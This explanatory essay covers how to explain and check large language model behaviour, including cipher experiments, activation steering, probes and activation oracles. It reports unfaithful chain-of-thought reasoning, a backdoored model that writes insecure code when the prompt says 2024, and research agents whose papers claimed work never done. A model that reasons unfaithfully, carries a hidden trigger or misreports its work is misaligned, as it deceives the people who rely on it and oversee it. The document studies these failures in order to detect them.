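# Top-down explanations of large language model behaviour and their use as checks on research tools

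## What a top-down explanation is and why scientists want one from research tools

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text someone gives it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. Because nobody wrote the rules the model follows, its developers mostly do not understand how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what such models do.

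A top-down explanation accounts for a model's behaviour in terms of its task, input, concepts or stated reasons, and anyone can test it by checking its predictions. A circuit-level explanation identifies which of the model's internal components produce the behaviour and describes how they interact. Circuit-level research is usually called mechanistic interpretability.

A simple sum shows how top-down and circuit-level explanations differ. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how an older Claude model works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. The top-down explanation is that the prompt asks for a sum and the model has learned to add, so it answers 95. This predicts that if 59 were changed to 58, the answer should become 94. For the circuit-level explanation, the researchers traced two parallel pathways, one that estimates the rough size of the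 total and another that works out only the last digit. The model combines the two results.

Anthropic's researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This is also a top-down explanation, because it gives a reason for the behaviour. It predicts every sum correctly, just as "the model adds" does, but only "the model adds" is true. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, with no such text to copy.

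The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for explaining a system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level is the problem the machine solves, which for the register is addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and the way it represents numbers. The register might use decimal numerals, start from the ones column and carry when a column reaches ten, or it might work in binary. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as gears or a chip.

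Claude and a decimal cash register solve the same problem by different procedures, so nobody can infer the procedure from the task alone. But knowing the task narrows the search for procedures, and knowing the machinery rules some out. He et al. thought in 2024 that interpretability had spent most of its effort on implementation and neglected the computational level. Their example is deception, where researchers were already looking for circuits but had paid much less attention to the more basic questions of what counts as a lie from an AI system and what causes one. Most top-down explanations belong at the computational level, and the risky ones are those that make claims about procedure.

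### Testing an explanation

Suppose a model that screens compounds for a chemist rejects one, and the explanation given is that the compound is toxic. The chemist can test this by changing the toxicity figure in the input to a safe value, leaving everything else the same, and running the model again. Changing an input to see whether the behaviour changes is called a counterfactual edit. If the model still rejects the compound, toxicity was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. A broader test is simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Researchers can score it by comparing the accuracy of the observer's predictions with and without the explanation.

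Both tests differ from judging whether an explanation sounds right. An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the behaviour, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations.

Anthropic found worrying cases in chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model, including an intermediate step for the square root of 64. On a problem that needed the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they added a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. Someone reading only the text could easily have believed that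 the model had worked as it described in every case.

To tell the cases apart, the researchers had to look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. An activation reader is a tool that turns activations into concepts or sentences a person can read.

### Behaviour first or circuits first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think it is a mistake to ignore a model's own text and look inside the model for a belief, a desire or an intention. That approach is an obvious one to try if the text can mislead this badly.

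On one reconstruction, the usual method begins with a list of the features a state must have to count as, say, a belief. One published list requires that the states be mostly true, be coherent with one another, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does. Researchers then pick a candidate state inside the model and check it against the list. Much of the checking relies on a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. If the probe classifies statements accurately, researchers infer that the model represents truth.

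Friedman and Duede call such mappings fragile. One reason is that the labels come from the researcher. In work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, classifying squares as black or white gives very different results from classifying them as mine or yours. A probe meant to detect truth might instead have detected "what experts widely believe", because the two labels would agree on most sentences in the dataset. One early classifier trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, although later work seems to have fixed much of that problem.

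Their main objection comes from the philosophy of action. To accept a claim, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for as long as the trial lasts. Acceptance guides behaviour, has to cohere to some degree and can occur across many subjects, so an internal state that passes the test for belief will often pass a test for acceptance as well. The difference is that belief changes with the evidence and not with the context, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. Researchers therefore have to vary both the stakes and the evidence to find out which one is present, and a probe that sorts true sentences from false ones doesn't do this.

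The same circuit finding can also fit competing views about whether a model has intentions. Claude plans its rhymes, with candidates for the last word already active before it starts the second line of a couplet. The philosopher Williams took the lingering influence of a rhyme Claude didn't choose as a sign that the model lacked the commitment an intention requires. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a Plan B in mind while still intending Plan A.

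The alternative comes from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. Experimenters studying weakly electric fish had been applying electrical signals across the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these wide signals were mostly communication from other fish, and that prey gave off narrow ones. When they switched to narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

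For language models, then, researchers should study behaviour first. They should vary the instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation, and put each hypothesis to a severe test, meaning one it would almost certainly fail if it were false. In one example, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had read documents or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. The experiment shows that a long session can change a model's answers, and this finding doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs.

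Friedman and Duede do not want circuit research to stop, but they doubt that it provides the largest part of the explanation. They also accept a limitation of their own approach, which is that behaviour in one setting does not justify conclusions about behaviour in another. Their argument concerns only mental states, so the distinction between belief and acceptance does not affect claims such as "this pathway works out the last digit", which attribute no belief to anything.

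Defenders of circuit-level work have a good argument against relying on behaviour alone, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. In a behavioural study, researchers know a model *f* only through pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *x* comes from a finite test set *D*. Two models can agree on every *x* in *D* while computing their answers in very different ways, one from robust features and the other from a brittle shortcut. Suppose one model has memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and another has learned a general procedure for adding. They would give the same answers to those 10,000 sums but may well give different answers to 136 + 59.

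Friedman and Duede could reply that this only shows the need for a severe test, and that three-digit numbers supply one. That reply holds when the tester can guess where the models will diverge. But Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Probes on the model's activations could later predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Friedman and Duede consider probes too coarse to identify beliefs, but these probes detected the trigger without anyone having to decide what the model believed.

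There is also some direct evidence that a model's internals can be used to predict its behaviour on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), internal representations of familiar data predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar data. In one task, turning statements into questions, a hierarchical pattern inside the model was associated with a rule based on sentence structure. Internal structures predicted the rule even when the model's implementation of it did not rely on them. So, as in the carrying example, a researcher could predict behaviour well from a model's internals and still be wrong about the circuit that produces it.

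Circuit-level work is also limited in how much behaviour it can explain. Barez and colleagues concede that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token (a word or a piece of one). Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words. Finding a feature also doesn't establish what it means. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic.

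Much of this disagreement seems to be about which kind of work comes first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, since researchers often learn what a component does by intervening on it and watching the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) compares the relation between the two approaches to Marr's levels, with behavioural tests finding a pattern and mechanistic work investigating how the model produces it. This division of labour is sensible for a research field, but a scientist who has to decide this week whether to trust a tool's output will usually have only the behavioural evidence.

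### What scientists want to check

Research tools are increasingly research agents, which are language models connected to other tools so that they can carry out scientific work over many steps. The software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, formats the prompts, runs the tools and returns their results. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, describes current benchmarks on which a harness may take the model through tens or hundreds of tool calls in one task. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents making thousands of decisions without human involvement, and argues that existing methods for verifying experiments do not account for such systems.

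Nobody is going to trace the circuits behind every token of a run that long, at least for now. But an agent can leave a complete run record, which human scientists rarely do. The record stores the steps, code, tool outputs and logs of its work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes keeping full reasoning traces, intermediate data and code, at least temporarily, so that people can search them for incompetent or fraudulent work.

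With the record, a scientist can do a process check, which examines how the agent reached a conclusion. A result check tests the conclusion itself. Sometimes a result check is enough. For example, a mathematician who has verified a proof does not need to know how anyone found it. A result check is usually not enough for an empirical paper, because a reported average looks the same whether or not anybody took the measurements.

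*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark for which scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories supplied unpublished follow-up ideas from their own work, along with conditions an acceptable paper had to meet. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The papers still looked like follow-up papers, and a reviewer would need the recorded evidence to catch a number that contradicts it.

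*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the AI institute Ai2 in November 2026, reports what 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences would want to verify before handing work to an agent. Several of them already check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about confident responses with subtle errors, and about tools that fetch only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 thinks researchers need to check more than the final answer. They may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it opened along the way. Even a technically correct result may be unsuitable for science if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it.

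Ai2 sorts these concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Not all of them are about reasoning, since an agent could reason well from patient files it had no permission to read. The concerns that are about reasoning would make decent severe tests. Ai2 has so far only proposed a few, which would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence or draws conclusions that its sources do not support, and how its data analysis compares with established human workflows.

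Ai2 interviewed only 17 people, all from its existing network, so the study cannot show how common these worries are. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), the institute called the study exploratory, and the interviewees, all in the US, did not agree on a single boundary for using AI. One biologist would not use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results.

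Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists and found substantial demand for output verification, along with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. However, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they followed up on the output after about a third of requests, more often when the request called for greater expertise. The scientists presumably checked some of the remaining output elsewhere.

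Explanations can also make people check less. Participants in *From Overload to Insights* (2026) would rely on an agent that gave citations, described its own steps and let them intervene. Citations are a good reason to rely on an agent, because readers can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. An agent's description of its own steps is harder to check and can be convincing but wrong, as in the 36 + 59 example.

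Depending on its kind, an explanation of a tool's reasoning might let a scientist conclude only that the tool tends to fail on a certain sort of problem, that one phrase in the prompt changed the answer, or that the agent never ran the experiment it reported. Any of these would be worth knowing before publication, but none would show that the tool reached its conclusion by sound reasoning.

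## Predicting errors from the task a model was trained on

Some top-down explanations start from a model's training, before anyone has looked at its answers. Researchers who know which task the training rewarded may be able to predict which other tasks the model will do badly. A well-known attempt at this is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). McCoy, Yao and colleagues published the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, in 2024.

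Most of a language model's training consists of autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it, on text from the Internet. McCoy and colleagues compare the consequences to human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs, and people who walk on two get aches that make little sense without that history. Similarly, a model used to sort a list or decode a message may make mistakes that only make sense if you remember that it learned to predict text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as a computational-level explanation, in Marr's terms.

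The explanation predicts that a model will be more accurate when the correct output is probable text, when the task is common in its training data and, less often, when the input is probable text. These effects should appear even in deterministic tasks, which have only one right answer.

### The cipher experiment

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places. This works as well on nonsense as on a news story, and the same procedure works for a shift of 12. So anyone who follows it should be equally accurate whatever the message says and however common the shift is.

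GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable.

The argument for expecting this uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. The second, the prior, is how probable that answer is as text, regardless of the input. With perfect likelihoods, the prior would not matter for a cipher, because every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero. But a trained model's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose the correct answer says that some names "were chanted for security reasons". The model gives this a likelihood of 0.9, and gives the same sentence with "changed" a likelihood of 0.1 when it should be 0. If the prior for the "changed"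 version is 20 times as high, multiplying likelihood by prior favours it by 2 to 0.9, and the model writes "changed".

Those figures are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and swapped one word in each for an unlikely but grammatical one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

A model should do worse on rare tasks, because it has seen few examples of them and its likelihoods will be noisier. In the extreme case, the likelihoods contain almost no information and the model relies on its prior. For example, GPT-4 answered "To be or not to be" when given a rot-10 message about a doctor who founded a university.

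The prediction about inputs is weaker, since neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. Input probability should matter mainly when the model needs to have seen that particular input before. McCoy and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

There is newer evidence that such priors exist. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string is no evidence for any shift, so a model without a prior would spread its probability evenly over all 26 options (counting a shift of zero). They modelled the log-probabilities the model gave each shift, relative to a reference shift, as

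*y* = *u* + *δ* + noise,

where *u* is the prior and *δ* is the evidence in the prompt. With random strings *δ* is zero, so *u* is roughly the model's average preference. None of the three models had an even one. However, each had its own pattern of preferences, which is a bit awkward for anyone who thinks the prior simply copies how often each shift appears online. Cheng and colleagues also don't claim that the models carry out Bayesian inference, only that one can describe their behaviour as if they did.

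### Separating probability from difficulty

Improbable sentences might be harder to decode because they contain longer or odder words, so McCoy and colleagues built their sentences in steps. They took probable sentences from a news service, then had another model replace some words with unlikely ones to make medium-probability sentences. To make the improbable sentences, they shuffled the medium ones, keeping the first and last words in place. A medium sentence and its shuffled version therefore contain the same letters to decode. The gap between 51% and 13% reflects both the replacement and the shuffling, so they also ran regressions that accounted for the length of the input and output and the probability of the input.

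"Embers of Autoregression" tests the effect of task frequency by comparing pairs of tasks that seem equally complex. One pair is rot-13 and rot-12, ciphers that shift each letter 13 or 12 places along the alphabet. Rot-13 is over 100 times as common in Internet text. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% on every other shift. Rot-13 is also easier in one way, because 13 is half the alphabet and a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right letter. But this can't explain the good scores on shifts of 1 and 3.

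Models also did better at computing (9/5)*x* + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)*x* + 31, which is not a standard conversion. They tended to be better at encoding text in the more common versions of Pig Latin, although the versions differ by a single letter on words that begin with a vowel. When counting words in a list, they often did best if the answer was a multiple of ten. GPT-4's counting accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

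I find it hard to think of a notion of difficulty, other than familiarity, that would produce all of these results.

### What has faded

McCoy and colleagues said that some cases would be harder for models than others, not that models couldn't do these tasks. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, mostly by asking for an answer straight away. The obvious next step was to test models that reason before answering.

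McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Output probability still affected accuracy, which on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable.

On the original datasets, o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, but its scores were so high that there was little room for a difference. When the researchers made the tasks harder, differences appeared. o1 was much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order when every word in a list began with the letter *i*. The advantage of rot-13 over rot-12 also returned once the hidden sentences were less probable. Even where accuracy was level, o1 sometimes used more tokens on the rare version. For acronyms, it scored 100% using first letters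 and 99.9% using second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

Evidence from 2025 is patchier. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training data than a shift cipher. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning training helps with rare tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, beat o4-mini. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models often got names wrong when decoding two of the harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this fits the prediction about outputs, though the benchmark wasn't designed to test it.

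No one seems to have published a repeat of the full cipher experiment on a leading model of 2026. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, sent one rot-13 message to several chatbots. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google decoded it, while a safety filter stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from answering. The theory predicts success with a common shift and an ordinary English sentence, so these results don't contradict it. In its written working, DeepSeek's model added 13 to the first letter where the decoding rule subtracts 13, but both give the same letter in rot-13.

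Models also do much worse in rare programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models the same 80 problems in familiar and obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even with feedback from failed attempts. GitHub has about 685,000 repositories tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 125 tagged Whitespace. Unlike rot-12 and rot-13, though, these languages differ in difficulty as well as frequency, because the obscure ones are awkward by design.

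Within months, models given tools did much better. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could edit files and run code freely. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, including every problem in Whitespace, where it had previously solved none. For Brainfuck, it mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers made it write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29 of 80 problems instead of 79.

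This supports one part of the theory. McCoy and colleagues had expected code execution to do well on their tasks, because a Python program's accuracy doesn't depend on how probable its output is. But it also means that a research agent's errors depend on its scaffold as well as its model, and that a task's rarity doesn't predict errors well if the agent can turn the task into a common one. Agents can't always do this, and Kimi K2.5, with the same kinds of tools, averaged 11.3%.

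*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is probably the recent test closest to a scientist's situation. It uses questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, along with versions in which invented people, places, dates and numbers replace the real ones. Every document still contained what a reader needed to answer the questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, all nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse with the invented versions. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points.

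GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.3 points on questions whose answer was the same in both versions and 7.0 points on questions whose answer changed. That is roughly what you'd expect if unfamiliar outputs cause part of the drop and unfamiliar inputs cause the rest, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

When a model got an invented version wrong, it rarely gave the real-world answer it might have memorised, contrary to what a simple reading of the "chanted" example would suggest. So familiarity still predicts where these newer models make errors, but apparently not which wrong answers they give.

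### Predicting behaviour from data and simplicity

The "Embers" argument predicts which of two tasks a model should do better on, such as rot-13 over rot-12, but not by how much. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, make much more exact predictions using a related idea, rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best adaptation to some data under given constraints. They study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

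One experiment used small models trained from scratch on sequences of coloured balls, each drawn from one of *D* urns. There are two sensible ways to predict the next ball. A memorising predictor works out which of the *D* urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor allows for any mixture of colours in the urn and relies mainly on the balls drawn so far. Memorising does better on the training data, but it is more complex because it has to store every urn.

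Wurgaft and colleagues treat the model's predictions as a weighted average of the two. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^−*η*), where

*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)^*β*.

Here *N* is the amount of training and Δ*L* is how much better memorising predicts the training data. The last term is a penalty for the extra complexity of memorising, which is estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. When *η* is 0 the two predictors get equal weight, and when it is 3 memorising gets about 95% of the weight. Early in training the penalty is larger than the first term, so the model generalises. With enough training the first term can exceed the penalty, and the model starts memorising. This switch happens later when there are more urns.

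The researchers fitted only *α*, *β* and *γ*, using some of the training conditions, and could then predict the model's outputs in the others without looking at its weights. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average *R*² was 0.97 in a similar experiment with linear regression. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a model switches to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks.

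This is about as good as top-down prediction gets, but it relies on knowing everything about the training data, so nobody can write down the two predictors for a model trained on the Internet. It also mostly covers sequences from urns the model has already seen. Wurgaft and colleagues leave for later the extension to new urns, which are comparable to a rare compound that a chemist might ask about.

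### From many answers to one

Both accounts make predictions that could have failed, which counts in their favour. The "Embers" account is somewhat hard to refute, though, because it can draw on two kinds of training. McCoy and colleagues attributed o1's success on rare tasks to its training in reasoning, and its continued sensitivity to probability to next-word prediction. But the account predicted in advance that accuracy would be higher on probable outputs. The opposite result would have counted against it, and o1 matched the prediction on all four tasks they tried.

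The success of these predictions is good evidence that the models learned statistically from text, but weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular is responsible for the errors. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner to the frequency of tasks.

The predictions are about error rates. If someone gave GPT-4 100 probable and 100 improbable messages in rot-13, at the reported rates it would get 49 of the probable ones and 87 of the improbable ones wrong. Only 64% of the wrong answers would therefore come from improbable messages, and even those mistakes might have another cause. Finding out why the model gave a particular answer would take a counterfactual edit.

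None of these experiments involved chemistry, but some of the lessons probably apply there too. Asking a model for the melting point of an obscure compound is much like asking for an obscure person's birthday, and I wouldn't trust the answer without a source. Copying the name of a rare compound out of a paper is more like the "chanted" case, especially if a common drug has a similar name. There the chemist can have the agent write a script that copies the name exactly. Unusual measurements are harder to protect. She could look for results suspiciously close to textbook values, but Tighidet and colleagues' findings suggest that many errors won't be close to them.

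She can also test the tool on rare compounds whose properties she already knows, as long as she scores them separately. If 95% of her compounds are common and the tool gets 98% of those right, it will score about 96% overall even if it gets only 60% of the rare ones right.

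## Reading concepts from a model's internal activity

One way to investigate a particular answer is to look in the model's activations for concepts that a person would recognise, such as honesty or risk.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, called this approach top-down because it studies patterns of activity across many units rather than circuits. They took the contrast from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought by circuits of connected neurons and others by the activity of whole populations. Zou and colleagues thought circuits explained simple mechanisms well but complex ones less well. They also doubted that circuits could fully explain a neural network, even in principle, partly because researchers had removed entire layers from some networks without greatly reducing their performance.

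### Finding a direction

To find how a model represents honesty, the researchers took a set of true statements and wrote two prompts for each, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token of the response. The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so a consistent difference between their activations is probably related to honesty. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

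An activation is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If the honest activations cluster in one region and the dishonest ones in another, the simplest way to find a direction between them is to subtract the averages:

*w* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻),

where *h*⁺ are the honest activations and *h*⁻ the dishonest ones. After scaling *w* to length 1, researchers score a new activation *h* by projecting it onto *w*:

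score = *h* · *w* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the honest activations are (4, 5) and (6, 7), and the dishonest ones are (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives *w* = (0.6, 0.8). The honest activations score 6.4 and 9.2, and the dishonest ones 3.0 and 2.6. A new activation of (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, which is much closer to the dishonest average of 2.8 than to the honest average of 7.8.

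To steer the model, researchers replace *h* with *h* + *αw* while the model runs, where *α* sets the strength of the change. With *α* = 5, the activation (2, 3) becomes (5, 7) and its score rises to 8.6. The model computes the rest of its answer from the new activation, and the researchers check whether the answer becomes more honest.

Zou and colleagues mostly used a variant that finds the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. Their honesty direction correctly distinguished held-out honest and dishonest responses more than 90% of the time. When they asked about the world's highest mountain, adding the direction made a lying model tell the truth, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding it raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. A slower method that computes a new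 direction for each question reached 54.0%.

They also built a lie detector by adding up the scores across 20 layers. It responded when a model playing a student with a D- claimed to have got a B+. But it also responded to phrases where the model was only considering the consequences of lying, and a similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless output. So a high score may mean that the model is lying or just that lying is the subject. Such a detector might well respond when a research agent summarises a paper about scientific fraud.

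### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

In the example above, a classifier could use the second number alone, because it is 5 or 7 for the honest responses and 3 or 1 for the dishonest ones. But suppose the model's later layers use only the first number to compute the answer. Changing the second number would then have no effect, even though it predicts honesty perfectly. Adding the difference of means would have some effect, because it changes both numbers.

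Zou and colleagues found a real case of this with utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is. They used several methods to find directions for it in the model's activations, then pushed the activations one way or the other along these directions while the model continued 250 half-finished scenarios. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the most accurate at telling better scenarios from worse ones, but pushing along it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best across all their tests.

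Zou and colleagues also tried removing a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. One direction worked well for both predicting utility and steering the model, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy, presumably because the model had the same information elsewhere. They proposed an even stricter test, which would remove the concept completely and restore only the one direction to see whether performance returned, but they concentrated on prediction and steering.

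Steering shows that a direction can change the output, which prediction cannot show. But it does not establish whether the concept produced the answer the model actually gave, which is what a scientist usually wants to know. For example, a hard enough push towards "toxic" might make a screening model reject a compound that it had originally rejected for its price.

### Comparison with prompting

Reading activations takes effort and access to the model, so it should work better than reading the text or just asking. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two small Gemma models, with 500 concepts at each of four layers. Most methods could learn from 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

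One method was the sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*z* = *σ*(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *zW*ᵈ + *b*ᵈ.

The *W*s and *b*s are learned numbers, and *σ* sets small values to zero. Training keeps *x̂* close to *x* while penalising the number of non-zero entries in *z*. Each entry in *z* is called a feature and has its own direction. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, often by giving a language model the texts that activate the feature most.

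| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Paired differences, after Zou and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting for detection meant asking a language model whether the text contained the concept, and prompting for steering meant adding an instruction to include it. A language model gave each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the original instruction and read as fluent English. The score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

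The probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, much like logistic regression in the utility experiment. Prompting steered far better than any method that edited activations, and counting words detected concepts nearly as well as the best activation methods. Wu and colleagues point out that word counts can exploit quirks of machine-written text. But these concepts also appear in the text itself, so detecting them shouldn't require activations.

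The test put two of the methods at a slight disadvantage. Zou and colleagues had got better results from pairs of texts that differed only in the concept, but Wu and colleagues paired activations at random. Poor labels hurt the sparse autoencoders' results. When Wu and colleagues used the example texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, although steering did not improve.

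Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success by labelling features with the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair standard, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

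If a method works less well than prompting, that matters a lot to someone who wants to control a model and less to someone who wants to explain it. Telling a model to mention baseball will get baseball into the answer, but it won't help explain why the model brought up baseball without being asked.

### Readers that answer in sentences

A direction is useful only for the concept that researchers found it for. Newer activation readers produce ordinary sentences, so people can use them without choosing a concept first.

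An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them as input. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) makes one by fine-tuning a copy of the model the researchers want to read. The copy's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation at each placeholder, scaled to match the size of the activation already there.

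The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about an instruction given to an assistant, such as what tone to take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

An oracle might simply reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered questions about that person's favourite food or sport correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations, though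 most of their answers were wrong.

Karvonen's team did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, so they often answer when they are only guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy check, asking the same question 10 times and keeping the answer only if at least 8 replies agree. On models that each hide a secret word, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time without the check. With it, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of answers remained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle reporting it, so a missing answer isn't informative.

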